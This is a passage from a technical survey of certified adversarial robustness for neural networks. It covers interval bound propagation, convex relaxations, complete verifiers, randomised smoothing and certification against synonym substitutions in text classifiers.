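The third condition is the straight line between the two ends of the graph. Every constraint is now linear, so finding the smallest margin is a linear program, a standard problem with reliable solvers. But this program has a variable for every unit in the network, and training would have to solve a separate one for each image and each wrong class.

Wong and Kolter use duality to avoid solving the linear program. Every linear program that minimizes a quantity has a dual, which maximizes another. Any feasible solution of the dual, even a poor one, gives a lower bound on the original minimum. Wong and Kolter show that running the network backwards produces such a solution. This backward pass is almost the same as backpropagation, except that it multiplies the signal by u/(u − ℓ) at each unstable unit. A single pass therefore gives a guaranteed lower bound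 on the margin.

The bounds ℓ and u come from the same calculation, applied one layer at a time. This step takes the most computation because it needs one pass for every input dimension and another for every unstable unit. Training a small MNIST network took about five hours on one graphics card and needed between 100 and 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training.

That network misclassified 1.80% of unaltered digits and 4.11% of those altered by PGD, so its true error under attack lies between 4.11% and the certified 5.82%. An ordinarily trained network of the same design misclassified 81.68% of digits under PGD, and the method could not certify any of its predictions. The bound is useful mainly for networks trained to make it small.

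The same calculation can screen inputs whose true label is unknown. The network's owner checks whether any change within the limit would alter the predicted label. If none would, the input cannot be a correctly classified image that was altered within that limit to make the network misclassify it. The check catches every adversarial example within the limit, but it also flags some inputs that are not adversarial.

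### Interval bound propagation

A year later, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, obtained better results with a much cruder bound. Interval bound propagation (IBP) keeps only a lowest and a highest possible value for each unit. For a linear layer with weights W and biases b, it describes each interval by its centre μ and radius r:

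new μ = Wμ + b,  new r = |W| r

Here |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The method applies each ReLU to both ends of its interval. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network.

A network with two inputs shows how the intervals become too wide. Let x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0.2, and let an attacker move each by up to 0.1. The hidden units are h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2), and the output is h2 − h1.

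1. The inputs range from 0.4 to 0.6 and from 0.1 to 0.3.
2. The difference x1 − x2 ranges from 0.1 to 0.5, and the sum x1 + x2 from 0.5 to 0.9. Both are always positive, so the ReLUs change nothing.
3. The lowest output is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the highest is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

The output's true range is only 0.2 to 0.6, because the ReLUs change nothing and the output is (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2. An output of 0 would require x1 to be 0.4 in the first unit and 0.6 in the second. Interval arithmetic ignores the fact that both units share the same inputs, so it cannot prove that the output stays above 0.1.

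The triangle relaxation does prove it. Neither unit is unstable, so the relaxation is exact and gives a minimum of 0.2. With a larger limit of 0.2, the input to h1 ranges from −0.1 to 0.7, and the unit becomes unstable. The backward pass starts with coefficients of 1 for h2 and −1 for h1, and multiplies the h1 coefficient by 0.7/0.8 = 0.875. This leaves coefficients of 0.125 for x1 and 1.875 for x2, which give 0.4375 at the original inputs. The attacker can lower this by the limit times the sum of the coefficients, 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, and the slack in the triangle lowers it by another 0.875 × 0.1 = 0.0875. The guaranteed minimum is therefore −0.05, compared with a true minimum of 0 and −0.4 from interval arithmetic.

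IBP succeeds because training changes the network until the crude bound fits it well. Gowal and colleagues compared the error that IBP alone guaranteed with the result of a mixed-integer solver, which can search all cases. On MNIST with a limit of 0.3, these were 8.21% and 8.05%. On CIFAR-10, they were 68.44% and 67.96% at 8/255, but 55.88% and 49.98% at 2/255, so the fit was looser at the smaller limit.

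Naive interval training is unstable, so Gowal and colleagues introduced it gradually. They began with the ordinary loss alone and shifted weight to the interval loss until each counted for half, while raising the perturbation limit from zero. They found the gradual increase in the limit was necessary. They also bounded the difference between two scores directly in the last layer, which avoids some of the loss of precision seen in the worked example. They often trained with a larger limit than they tested with, such as 0.4 for a test at 0.3.

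For a small MNIST network, one pass over the training data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 with IBP, 8.5 with seven-step PGD training, and two minutes with a 2018 extension of Wong and Kolter's method. IBP's speed made it possible to train larger networks. On ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, a network with 8 million weights had a certified accuracy of 6.13% at 1/255, which is poor but well above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. Clean accuracy fell from 51.16% to 15.96%.

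Gowal and colleagues also give an example of PGD missing a change that fools the network. They ran 200 PGD steps from each of ten random starts on an image of a handwritten 8, with changes limited to 0.1, and the network still classified it as an 8. An exhaustive search found a change within that limit that made the network classify it as a 2.

### The paradox of certified training

Training with tighter bounds usually produces worse networks, even though tighter bounds can certify more images on any given network. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same MNIST network with several relaxations at a limit of 0.3. They scored each relaxation's tightness by how many images it could certify on an ordinary network across a range of limits.

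| Relaxation used in training | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals (IBP) | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Wong and Kolter's triangle bound | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The problem must be in finding good weights. Jovanović and colleagues prove that if one relaxation is strictly tighter than another, the best network for the tighter one is at least as certifiable. hBox is strictly tighter than IBP, so weights that certify at least as well as IBP's best exist for hBox, but gradient descent does not find them. The two obstacles they identify are that some relaxations make the training loss discontinuous and some make it highly sensitive to small changes in the weights.

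In the two-input network, a tiny change in a bias can make the hBox bound jump. hBox keeps the exact formula for a stable unit but replaces an unstable one with a plain interval. With the limit at 0.15 and a bias b added to the first unit, h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2 + b), and the lowest input to this unit is exactly b. The guaranteed minimum output is about 0.1 if b is slightly above zero, but about −0.2 if b is slightly below zero. The gradient is the same on both sides, so it does not reflect the jump. IBP gives about −0.2 on both sides, which is a worse bound when b is above zero but lets training proceed smoothly.

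CROWN has a similar defect, because it picks one of two lower lines for each unstable unit, depending on whether u or −ℓ is larger. Jovanović and colleagues do not identify the triangle bound as discontinuous, so on their account its weakness is sensitivity. Its factors u/(u − ℓ) depend on all the earlier weights, and a gradient computed at one setting soon becomes a poor guide as the weights change.

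This explanation fits the results, but the properties are hard to test separately. When Jovanović and colleagues modified a relaxation to improve one property, they often made another worse. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) accepts their diagnosis and smooths the training loss so that tight relaxations become usable. The paradox also has an exception at small limits. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the 2018 extension of the triangle method had a certified accuracy of 53.89%, compared with 50.02% for IBP.

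### Mixing attacks with interval bounds

Interval bounds exaggerate the attacker's power, so training on them alone forces a network to give up accuracy in order to resist changes that cannot happen. The leading methods now aim for a value between the loss under attack and the interval bound. SABR first uses PGD to find a harmful change, and then computes intervals over a small box around it instead of over the whole perturbation set. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average:

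loss = (1 − α) · loss under attack + α · interval bound

Setting α = 0 gives adversarial training, and α = 1 gives pure IBP. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) calls a loss "expressive" if it can vary continuously between these extremes.

The mixed loss is no longer an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low training loss does not prove that the model is robust. After training, a separate verifier provides the proofs by checking each test image against the whole perturbation set. Training can therefore use a convenient approximation without weakening the final guarantee.

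Two methods from 2026 add a teacher, an adversarially trained network that a second network learns to imitate. De Palma's CC-Dist trains the second network to match the teacher's internal features. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, trains the second network's predictions on attacked images to match the teacher's predictions on clean ones, and adds the interval loss separately.

The table compares the original methods with the strongest later results for ReLU networks. The 2025 figures come from CTBench, a library that retrains competing methods in a common setting. TAPS and its variant STAPS lead there on MNIST. TAPS trains the first part of a network with intervals and the rest with attacks.

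| Dataset and ℓ∞ limit | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Wong and Kolter, 2017 | 98.20% | 94.18% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Gowal and colleagues, 2018 | 98.94% | 97.77% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | TAPS/STAPS, 2025 | 99.16% | 98.52% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | AD-CERT, 2026 | 99.25% | 98.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Gowal and colleagues, 2018 | 98.34% | 91.95% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | TAPS/STAPS, 2025 | 98.56% | 93.95% |
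| MNIST, 0.3 | AD-CERT, 2026 | 98.85% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Gowal and colleagues, 2018 | 70.16% | 50.02% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP, 2025 | 78.82% | 64.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-Dist, 2026 | 81.55% | 64.60% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT, 2026 | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Gowal and colleagues, 2018 | 49.49% | 32.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP, 2025 | 54.28% | 35.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-Dist, 2026 | 55.13% | 35.52% |
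| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT, 2026 | 53.69% | 35.84% |

Progress has been substantial at 2/255 but has nearly stopped at 8/255. Plain IBP, retrained in CTBench with better initialisation and tuning, reaches 35.28% certified accuracy at 8/255, only about half a point below AD-CERT, and 55.99% at 2/255, nine points below. Mixing in attacks therefore helps mostly when the perturbation set is small.

Differences between the newest methods are too small to rank them with confidence. Over six training runs, De Palma found that CC-Dist averaged 35.05% certified accuracy at 8/255, with a margin of error of half a point. Changing the training setup can shift the result by far more. When Melis and colleagues retrained CC-Dist at 2/255 with their own teacher and settings, its certified accuracy was 59.80%, almost five points below the figure in the table.

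Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, object to comparing methods at single settings. Each method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, so the comparison depends on which trade-off was chosen for each. They used automated tuning to find the best available trade-offs for each method, and often found settings that beat the published ones on both measures. Recent gains were much smaller than earlier papers had suggested, especially when larger changes to the input were allowed. SABR tended to do best when clean accuracy mattered most, and MTL-IBP when certified accuracy did.

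Other architectures do better at 8/255. SortNet, which limits how much its output can change for a given change in the input, reaches 40.39% certified and 54.84% clean accuracy. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) reached 41.78% certified accuracy, higher than any of the 2025 and 2026 figures above, by adding generated training images. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 measurement in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy, so further gains from data alone would soon require far more images. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks are fundamentally limited at this perturbation size.

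### What complete verifiers can handle

Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves a claim about a network or finds a counterexample. The most successful is α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. It won the annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, every year from 2021 to 2025 (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, *Clip-and-Verify*) and came first again among 13 tools in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

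In a strategy called branch and bound, the program starts with a relaxation and splits the problem only if the bound is too weak. In the two-input network with a limit of 0.2, the triangle bound of −0.05 is too weak to prove that the output stays above −0.01. Splitting on the sign of x1 − x2 gives the proof. If the difference is negative, h1 is zero and the output is x1 + x2, which is at least 0.3. If it is positive, the output is 2·x2, which is at least 0. Both cases are exact, so the output always stays above −0.01 within the limit.

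A network with k unstable units may need up to 2^k cases, so good bounds matter. α,β-CROWN improves its bounds by gradient ascent, adjusting slopes that Wong and Kolter fix in advance. It also includes the conditions from each split in the bound and runs many of these calculations in parallel on graphics cards. According to Ladner and colleagues, it supports convolutional, recurrent and transformer networks, and many functions besides ReLU.

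According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems for VGG16, a 16-layer image classifier, and 62.5% of those for vision transformers. A problem counts as solved if the tool finds either a proof or a counterexample. It found proofs for all 125 of the transformer problems it solved, and counterexamples for all 43 of the traffic-sign recognition problems it solved. Because of this, and because the organisers cap the total time for each set of problems at six hours, these percentages are a poor guide to certified accuracy on a full test set.

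Verifiers still largely fail to certify adversarially trained networks. De Palma ran a verifier with bounds like those of α,β-CROWN for up to 600 seconds per image, but it certified only 1.2% of the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images against perturbations of up to 2/255 and none at 8/255.

Even a completed proof may not quite cover the network as it runs, because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers while computers round them. Ladner and colleagues warn that an input extremely close to a boundary may count as a counterexample on one system and not on another. The 2026 rules fix the software version and do not allow a counterexample that works only within a rounding tolerance to overturn another tool's proof.

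### Interval bounds for synonym swaps

In text, an attacker can replace words with synonyms. If each of 100 words has five alternatives, there are 6^100 possible versions, far too many to test one by one. Jia and colleagues applied interval bounds to this problem in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), as did Huang and colleagues in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019).

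A language model represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers, so swapping a word for a synonym replaces one vector with another. An interval from the lowest to the highest value in each position of the vector can cover all the synonyms of a word at once. Huang and colleagues start with a tighter enclosure, a convex shape with a limited number of corners that contains the possible inputs. They run the first layer on each corner and record the lowest and highest value of every unit. These bounds are exact for a linear layer followed by an increasing function, because the extremes occur at corners. They then use ordinary interval arithmetic for the remaining layers.

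Interval bounds suit models that assign one vector to each word, but BERT, a large pretrained transformer, splits words into subword pieces. A synonym may have more pieces than the original word, which shifts everything after it and leaves no fixed set of positions for the intervals to cover. Depth is also a problem because intervals tend to widen with each layer, and attention layers multiply uncertain quantities together. In *SAFER*, Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) avoided both problems by using only the model's outputs, averaged over random substitutions. They describe their method as the first to certify systems as large as BERT with practically meaningful accuracy.

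Verification of transformers has since improved. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) gives more precise bounds for attention layers, and argues that a certificate for every change up to ε in the input vectors also rules out any synonym attack within that range. In *S-GBT*, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) bound the curvature of a model's output as well as its slope, and report gains of up to 23.4% in certified accuracy against word substitutions. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) applies interval training to recurrent and state-space models, which read text in sequence.

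These advances weaken the objection that transformers are too complicated to bound, but they do not solve the subword problem. The 2026 transformer certificate applies to an input with a fixed number of vectors. It covers a synonym only if the synonym has the same number of pieces and its vectors lie within ε of the original ones. Covering the other synonyms this way would need a separate proof for each arrangement of pieces, and ten words with one longer synonym each produce 1,024 arrangements.

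## Randomised smoothing: guarantees from averaging over noise

Relaxations and interval bounds must track a change to the input through every layer of a network, which limits the networks they can handle. Randomised smoothing needs only the network's answers. It runs the network on many copies of an input, each with random noise added, and returns the most common answer. A small deliberate change to the input hardly affects which noisy copies are likely, so it can have little effect on how often the network gives each answer.

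Lecuyer and colleagues proved the first guarantee of this kind, using inequalities from differential privacy, a theory of how much one person's data can influence a published statistic. Their bound was loose, and in 2019 *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, gave the tightest possible bound for Gaussian noise.

### The smoothed classifier and its radius

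The method starts from any network, the base classifier f, and builds a smoothed classifier g from it. For an image x, g returns the class that f is most likely to give to a noisy copy of x. The noise shifts every pixel value independently by a Gaussian amount with standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability of the most likely class and p_B that of the runner-up. Then g gives the same answer for every change whose ℓ2 length is below

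R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and f labels at least 99% of the noisy copies "dog". No other class can have more than 1%, so the formula simplifies to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A) = 0.5 × 2.326 = 1.16. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a change of length 1 could move 1,000 of those values by eight levels out of 255 each. The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against, since an ImageNet photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and noise of 0.5 per value has a typical length of 0.5 × √150,528, or 194.

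More noise increases the factor σ but also makes the image harder to recognise, which lowers p_A. The base classifier therefore has to classify noisy images well, so Cohen and colleagues train it on images with the same amount of noise. Without such training, certified accuracy can fall to about the level of guessing. For uniform noise on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists a certified accuracy of 59.4% with noisy training images and 10.4% without them. Both figures are for attacks whose absolute changes to the image sum to at most 1.0.

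### Proof by the worst possible classifier

The proof uses the worst base classifier for the defender among all those that label 99% of the noisy copies of x "dog". If the attacker adds a change δ of length r to x, the noisy copies cluster around x + δ, and the worst classifier is the one that labels the fewest of these copies "dog".

The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, shows how to construct the worst classifier. The construction ranks all possible noisy images by how much more likely they are around x than around x + δ, then labels them "dog" from the top down until they account for 99% of the noisy copies of x. With Gaussian noise, an image's rank depends only on how far it lies in the direction of δ, so the worst classifier is linear, with a boundary perpendicular to δ.

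Since 99% of the noisy copies of x lie on the "dog" side, the boundary is 2.326 standard deviations from x, a distance of 1.16. The attack shortens this distance to 1.16 − r, and the share of "dog" labels becomes Φ((1.16 − r)/0.5), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The share is 91% for r = 0.5, 63% for r = 1, and one half for r = 1.16. Any other classifier that starts from 99% keeps at least as large a share, so "dog" keeps its majority everywhere within a radius of 1.16.

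The same construction shows that the bound is tight. The linear classifier is a possible base classifier, and it fails just beyond the radius, so the class probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gives a second proof that explains the term for the runner-up. A change of length r to the input can move Φ⁻¹(p) by at most r/σ for any class. An attacker can lower the leading class's value and raise the runner-up's by at most this amount, so the prediction cannot change while r is less than σ/2 times the gap between the two values.

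### Sampling, confidence and abstention

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a deep network, so the certification procedure estimates it by Monte Carlo sampling, which means running the network on random draws of the noise:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many receive the candidate class.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound on p_A that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
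4. If the bound is above one half, return the class and the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

In the example above, the network would have to label about 99,100 of the 100,000 copies "dog" for the lower bound to reach 0.99.

The number of samples also caps the radius. If all 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound is 0.001^(1/100,000), or 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. With 10,000 copies the cap is 3.2σ. At σ = 0.5, ten times as many samples raise the largest possible radius only from 1.6 to 1.9.

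On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at radius 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 67%. At radius 3 they certified 12%, with a clean accuracy of 44%. Lecuyer and colleagues had certified 16% at radius 0.5, and no other certified defence had worked on full-size ImageNet photographs. On CIFAR-10, smoothing a 110-layer network gave higher certified accuracy at every radius than the 2018 extension of Wong and Kolter's method. When both methods used the same small architecture, smoothing still did better at all but the smallest radii. Smoothing can use a base classifier of any complexity, whereas Wong and Kolter's training has to keep the network simple enough for its bound.

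Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on a graphics card, and certifying one CIFAR-10 image took 15 seconds. Predicting a label without a certificate requires far fewer noisy copies of the image. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, and the classifier abstained on 12% of ImageNet photographs. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

An attacker can exploit this option to abstain. If a change to the input lowers the leading class's probability to just over half, the exact smoothed classifier still answers correctly, but a vote over a limited number of noisy copies is too close to decide, so the classifier abstains. The certificate rules out a wrong class inside the radius, but not a forced abstention.

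### Adversarial training that enlarges the certificate

The radius formula holds regardless of how the base classifier was trained, so any training that raises p_A enlarges the certified radius. At σ = 0.5, raising p_A from 0.90 to 0.99 increases the radius from 0.64 to 1.16. Salman and colleagues raised p_A with adversarial training, using attacks on the smoothed classifier instead of the base classifier.

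Their attack, SmoothAdv, searches within an ℓ2 limit for the change that maximizes

−log( average over noise of the probability that the network gives the correct class )

An earlier attack averaged the losses of the individual noisy copies instead, and it worked poorly. Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on one noisy copy and 0.001 on another. Lowering the second probability to 0.00001 raises the average of the two losses from 3.5 to 5.8, although the network already misclassified that copy. The SmoothAdv loss stays at 0.80 because the average probability hardly changes. Maximizing the earlier loss can therefore favor changes to copies that are already misclassified, while maximizing the SmoothAdv loss favors changes that affect the overall result.

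For each training image, the procedure draws between one and eight noise patterns. It attacks the image by taking a few gradient steps on the SmoothAdv loss, averaged over these patterns, then adds the same patterns to the attacked image and trains the network on the results. Certification is unchanged and does not use the attack, so a weak attack lowers certified accuracy somewhat but cannot make a certificate invalid.

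On ImageNet, certified accuracy rose from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5 and from 29% to 37% at radius 1.5. On CIFAR-10 it rose more, from 43% to 58% at radius 0.5 and from 22% to 38% at radius 1. Pre-training on other images and adding unlabelled ones raised it to 63% at radius 0.5. Ordinary PGD training of the base network, with or without added noise, gave noticeably smaller certificates. Clean accuracy sometimes fell slightly. Training on larger attacks raised certified accuracy at large radii but lowered it at small ones.

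### Removing the noise before classifying

Training a network on noisy images takes time and lowers its clean accuracy. Denoised smoothing, a method from 2020, avoids this by putting a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. The guarantee still holds because the theorem allows any base classifier, including the denoiser and classifier combined.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in many steps, so their training consists of recovering images from noise of every strength. At step t, such a model expects an image multiplied by √α_t plus noise of variance 1 − α_t. To use it for smoothing, one picks the step at which

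σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t

multiplies the noisy image by √α_t, runs the denoiser once, and passes the result to the classifier. Neither network needs further training.

The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, with the clean accuracy of the same smoothed model in brackets.

| ℓ2 radius | Cohen and colleagues | Salman and colleagues | Carlini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% (67%) | 56% (65%) | 71.1% (82.8%) |
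| 1.0 | 37% (57%) | 43% (54%) | 54.3% (77.1%) |
| 1.5 | 29% (57%) | 37% (54%) | 38.1% (77.1%) |
| 2.0 | 19% (44%) | 27% (40%) | 29.5% (60.0%) |
| 3.0 | 12% (44%) | 20% (40%) | 13.1% (60.0%) |

Part of the improvement comes from larger networks and more training data. The classifier has 305 million weights and the diffusion model has 552 million, and the classifiers in the two older columns were trained without additional images. In a CIFAR-10 experiment, both networks were trained only on CIFAR-10, and the classifier was fine-tuned on denoised images. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 63.8%, compared with 60.4% for the best earlier result without extra data, so diffusion denoising helps even without the additional images.

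At radius 3 the method does worse than specially trained networks, the best of which reached 23.4%. Carlini and colleagues suggest that when the noise is very strong, a diffusion model generates content that wasn't in the original image, sometimes including an object of another class. The usual many-step process makes this worse because it adds fresh noise at each step. It produces sharp pictures of the wrong thing, while a single step produces a blurred but mostly faithful picture. A sampler that adds no fresh noise beat the single step in their CIFAR-10 tests, but it needed 35 runs of the diffusion model per noisy copy.

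Later work has tried to close the gap between denoised and real images. *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) denoises the image and then smooths again around the result. They report 53.0% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1.5, compared with 36.0% for the best of eight earlier methods in their tests. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier to tolerate the errors the denoiser introduces, and reports significant gains on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), which guides a many-step denoiser, reports mixed results. On 250 ImageNet photographs, one version had the best clean accuracy, but taking five votes instead of one raised certified accuracy and lowered clean accuracy.

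### Weak guarantees for ℓ∞ changes

Gaussian smoothing certifies robustness to changes of bounded ℓ2 size, while most work on adversarial training bounds the ℓ∞ size. A change that moves each of d values by at most ε has ℓ2 length at most ε√d, so a certificate with ℓ2 radius r also covers every change of ℓ∞ size up to r/√d.

This conversion works well for small images and small limits. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a limit of 2/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 0.435. Salman and colleagues' best model had 68.2% certified accuracy at that radius and 86.2% clean accuracy. Its certified accuracy is higher than the 65.08% that AD-CERT reached in 2026 with interval bounds, but some of the models Salman and colleagues chose from had extra training data, and their certificates hold only with high probability. At 8/255, the required radius is 1.74, and their models certify at most about 25% of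 images, compared with 35.84% for AD-CERT.

ImageNet photographs are much harder to certify. Even a limit of 1/255 requires a radius of 1.5, at which Salman and colleagues certified 38.2%. A limit of 8/255 would require a radius of 12.2. With 100,000 samples the radius cannot exceed 3.8σ, so the noise would need a standard deviation of at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white.

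Other kinds of noise do not solve the problem. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, prove that any noise that guarantees robustness to ℓ∞ changes of size ε for every base classifier must have variance at least proportional to dε² in almost every pixel. They conclude that the noise eventually overwhelms the information in the image. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) shows that, for a broad class of noise drawn independently from the same distribution for each pixel, the largest certifiable ℓ∞ radius shrinks as 1/√d. Gaussian noise is within a constant factor of the best in that class.

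The dependence on d is less damaging when extra pixels only enlarge the same picture. Cohen and colleagues point out that high-resolution images remain recognisable under stronger noise. If each pixel becomes a block of 4 × 4 identical pixels, averaging over the block reduces the noise by a factor of four, so a classifier can tolerate four times as much. The ℓ2 radius and √d then both grow fourfold, so the ℓ∞ radius stays the same.

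### Cost, and which model the certificate covers

Certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with 100,000 samples each would take more than 1,500 hours on a graphics card, according to *RRISE* (2026), which proposes a surrogate model to estimate the radius. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing* replaces much of the sampling with a calculation on a linear approximation of the network around each input. It reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing and nearly ten times the speed, but it relies on an approximation that plain sampling avoids. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) offers proxy certificates that need less computation. Their guarantees are marginal, meaning the stated error rate holds on average over many inputs, not for each input.

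*LipNeXt* (2026) obtains deterministic certificates without sampling. It uses networks whose output can change only by a limited amount for a given change in the input, and scales them up to billions of weights. *LipNeXt* argues that even a 0.1% rate of false certificates makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that lowering the rate would take many more samples. The second claim is too strong, because in the earlier example with 99,100 "dog" votes, reducing the permitted chance of error from one in a thousand to one in a million shrinks the radius only from 1.16 to 1.15, with no extra samples. The computation that sampling requires is a better objection, since every certificate takes thousands or tens of thousands of runs.

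The certificate also covers only the smoothed classifier, as Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) note in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*. The base network can be as easy to fool as before. An owner who certifies the smoothed model but runs the base network once per image to save time has no guarantee.

### The total variation bound

Words are discrete, so adding Gaussian noise to them makes no sense. Smoothing still works with other kinds of randomness, because its guarantee depends on a general property of averages.

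Let h be any score between 0 and 1, and let P and Q be two probability distributions over inputs, such as the random copies of an original text and those of an altered one. The difference between the average scores is

average of h under P − average of h under Q = sum over inputs z of h(z) · (P(z) − Q(z))

This sum is largest when h is 1 wherever P(z) exceeds Q(z) and 0 everywhere else. What remains is the sum of the positive differences, which is the total variation distance TV(P, Q). The negative differences add up to the same amount, because both distributions sum to 1, so the limit applies in both directions:

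| average of h under P − average of h under Q | ≤ TV(P, Q)

The distance also equals 1 minus the overlap, which is the sum, over all inputs z, of the smaller of P(z) and Q(z). Suppose P and Q each pick a word from their own list of ten with equal probability, and the lists share nine words. The overlap is 0.9 and the distance is 0.1, so a score that averages 0.8 under P must average at least 0.7 under Q.

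The bound requires no information about the model except the range of its scores, so it applies to a document's relevance score as well as to a class probability. CertDR and RobustMask use smoothing to certify search rankings. For a classifier, h is 1 when the base network returns the leading class and 0 otherwise. If that class has probability p and p − TV(P, Q) is above one half, it keeps its majority under every allowed change. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) generalises smoothing further, to any noise and any measure of distance between distributions, and applies it to attackers who alter training labels.

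This generality can make the bound looser. For Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the total variation bound certifies a radius of only 0.66, compared with 1.16 from the Neyman-Pearson argument. The radius is smaller because the total variation bound allows for the score that changes most between P and Q, whatever its average under P, while the Neyman-Pearson argument considers only scores that average at least 0.99 under P.

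### Random synonyms

SAFER, by Ye and colleagues, defends against an attacker who may replace every word of a text with a synonym from a fixed table. It replaces each word with a random word from that word's perturbation set and takes a vote over the classifier's predictions for the resulting texts. Ye and colleagues group words into clusters in which a chain of synonyms connects any two words. A word's perturbation set contains the K words in its cluster most similar to it, or the whole cluster if that has fewer than K words.

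If the attacker swaps a word for a synonym, the perturbation set changes too, but the old and new sets usually share many words. For each word, let the overlap be the smallest share of its set that any of its synonyms' sets also contain. Since the method replaces each word independently, the overlaps multiply, and the probability of any class can change by at most

q = 1 − (overlap of word 1) × (overlap of word 2) × …

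Here q is the total variation distance for the worst set of swaps. The attacker can lower the correct class's probability and raise the runner-up's by up to q each, so the certificate requires the gap between them to exceed 2q.

The product falls quickly as the text gets longer. Ten words with overlaps of 0.98 give q = 0.18 and require a gap of 0.37. If the overlaps are 0.90, q is 0.65 and no gap is large enough. SAFER can still certify long reviews because all the words in a small cluster have the same perturbation set. Their overlap is 1, so swapping one for another doesn't affect the vote. Only words in clusters larger than K reduce the product.

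Ye and colleagues estimate the probabilities from 5,000 random texts and allow a 1% chance of a false certificate. With two classes, allowing for sampling error adds 0.046 to the required gap. They also prove that the bound can't be improved without knowing more about the model. Unlike in the Gaussian case, the total variation bound is tight here, because any text that both distributions can produce has the same probability under each.

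On IMDB film reviews, which the model sorts into positive and negative, the choice of K had a large effect on a small convolutional network:

| K | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% |
| 50 | 88.48% | 77.32% |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% |
| 250 | 84.83% | 79.98% |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% |

Larger sets overlap more, which brings certified accuracy closer to clean accuracy, but they replace words with less similar ones and make the texts harder to classify. The two interval methods from 2019 certified 79.74% and 78.74% with the same kind of network. With BERT, which the interval methods could not handle, SAFER certified 87.35%. An ordinary BERT model had 91% clean accuracy but only 20.1% accuracy under a known synonym attack. On Amazon reviews with five classes, SAFER certified 24.92%, compared with 14.00% for the better interval method. None of these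 figures applies to an attacker who uses words outside the synonym table.

### Random removal

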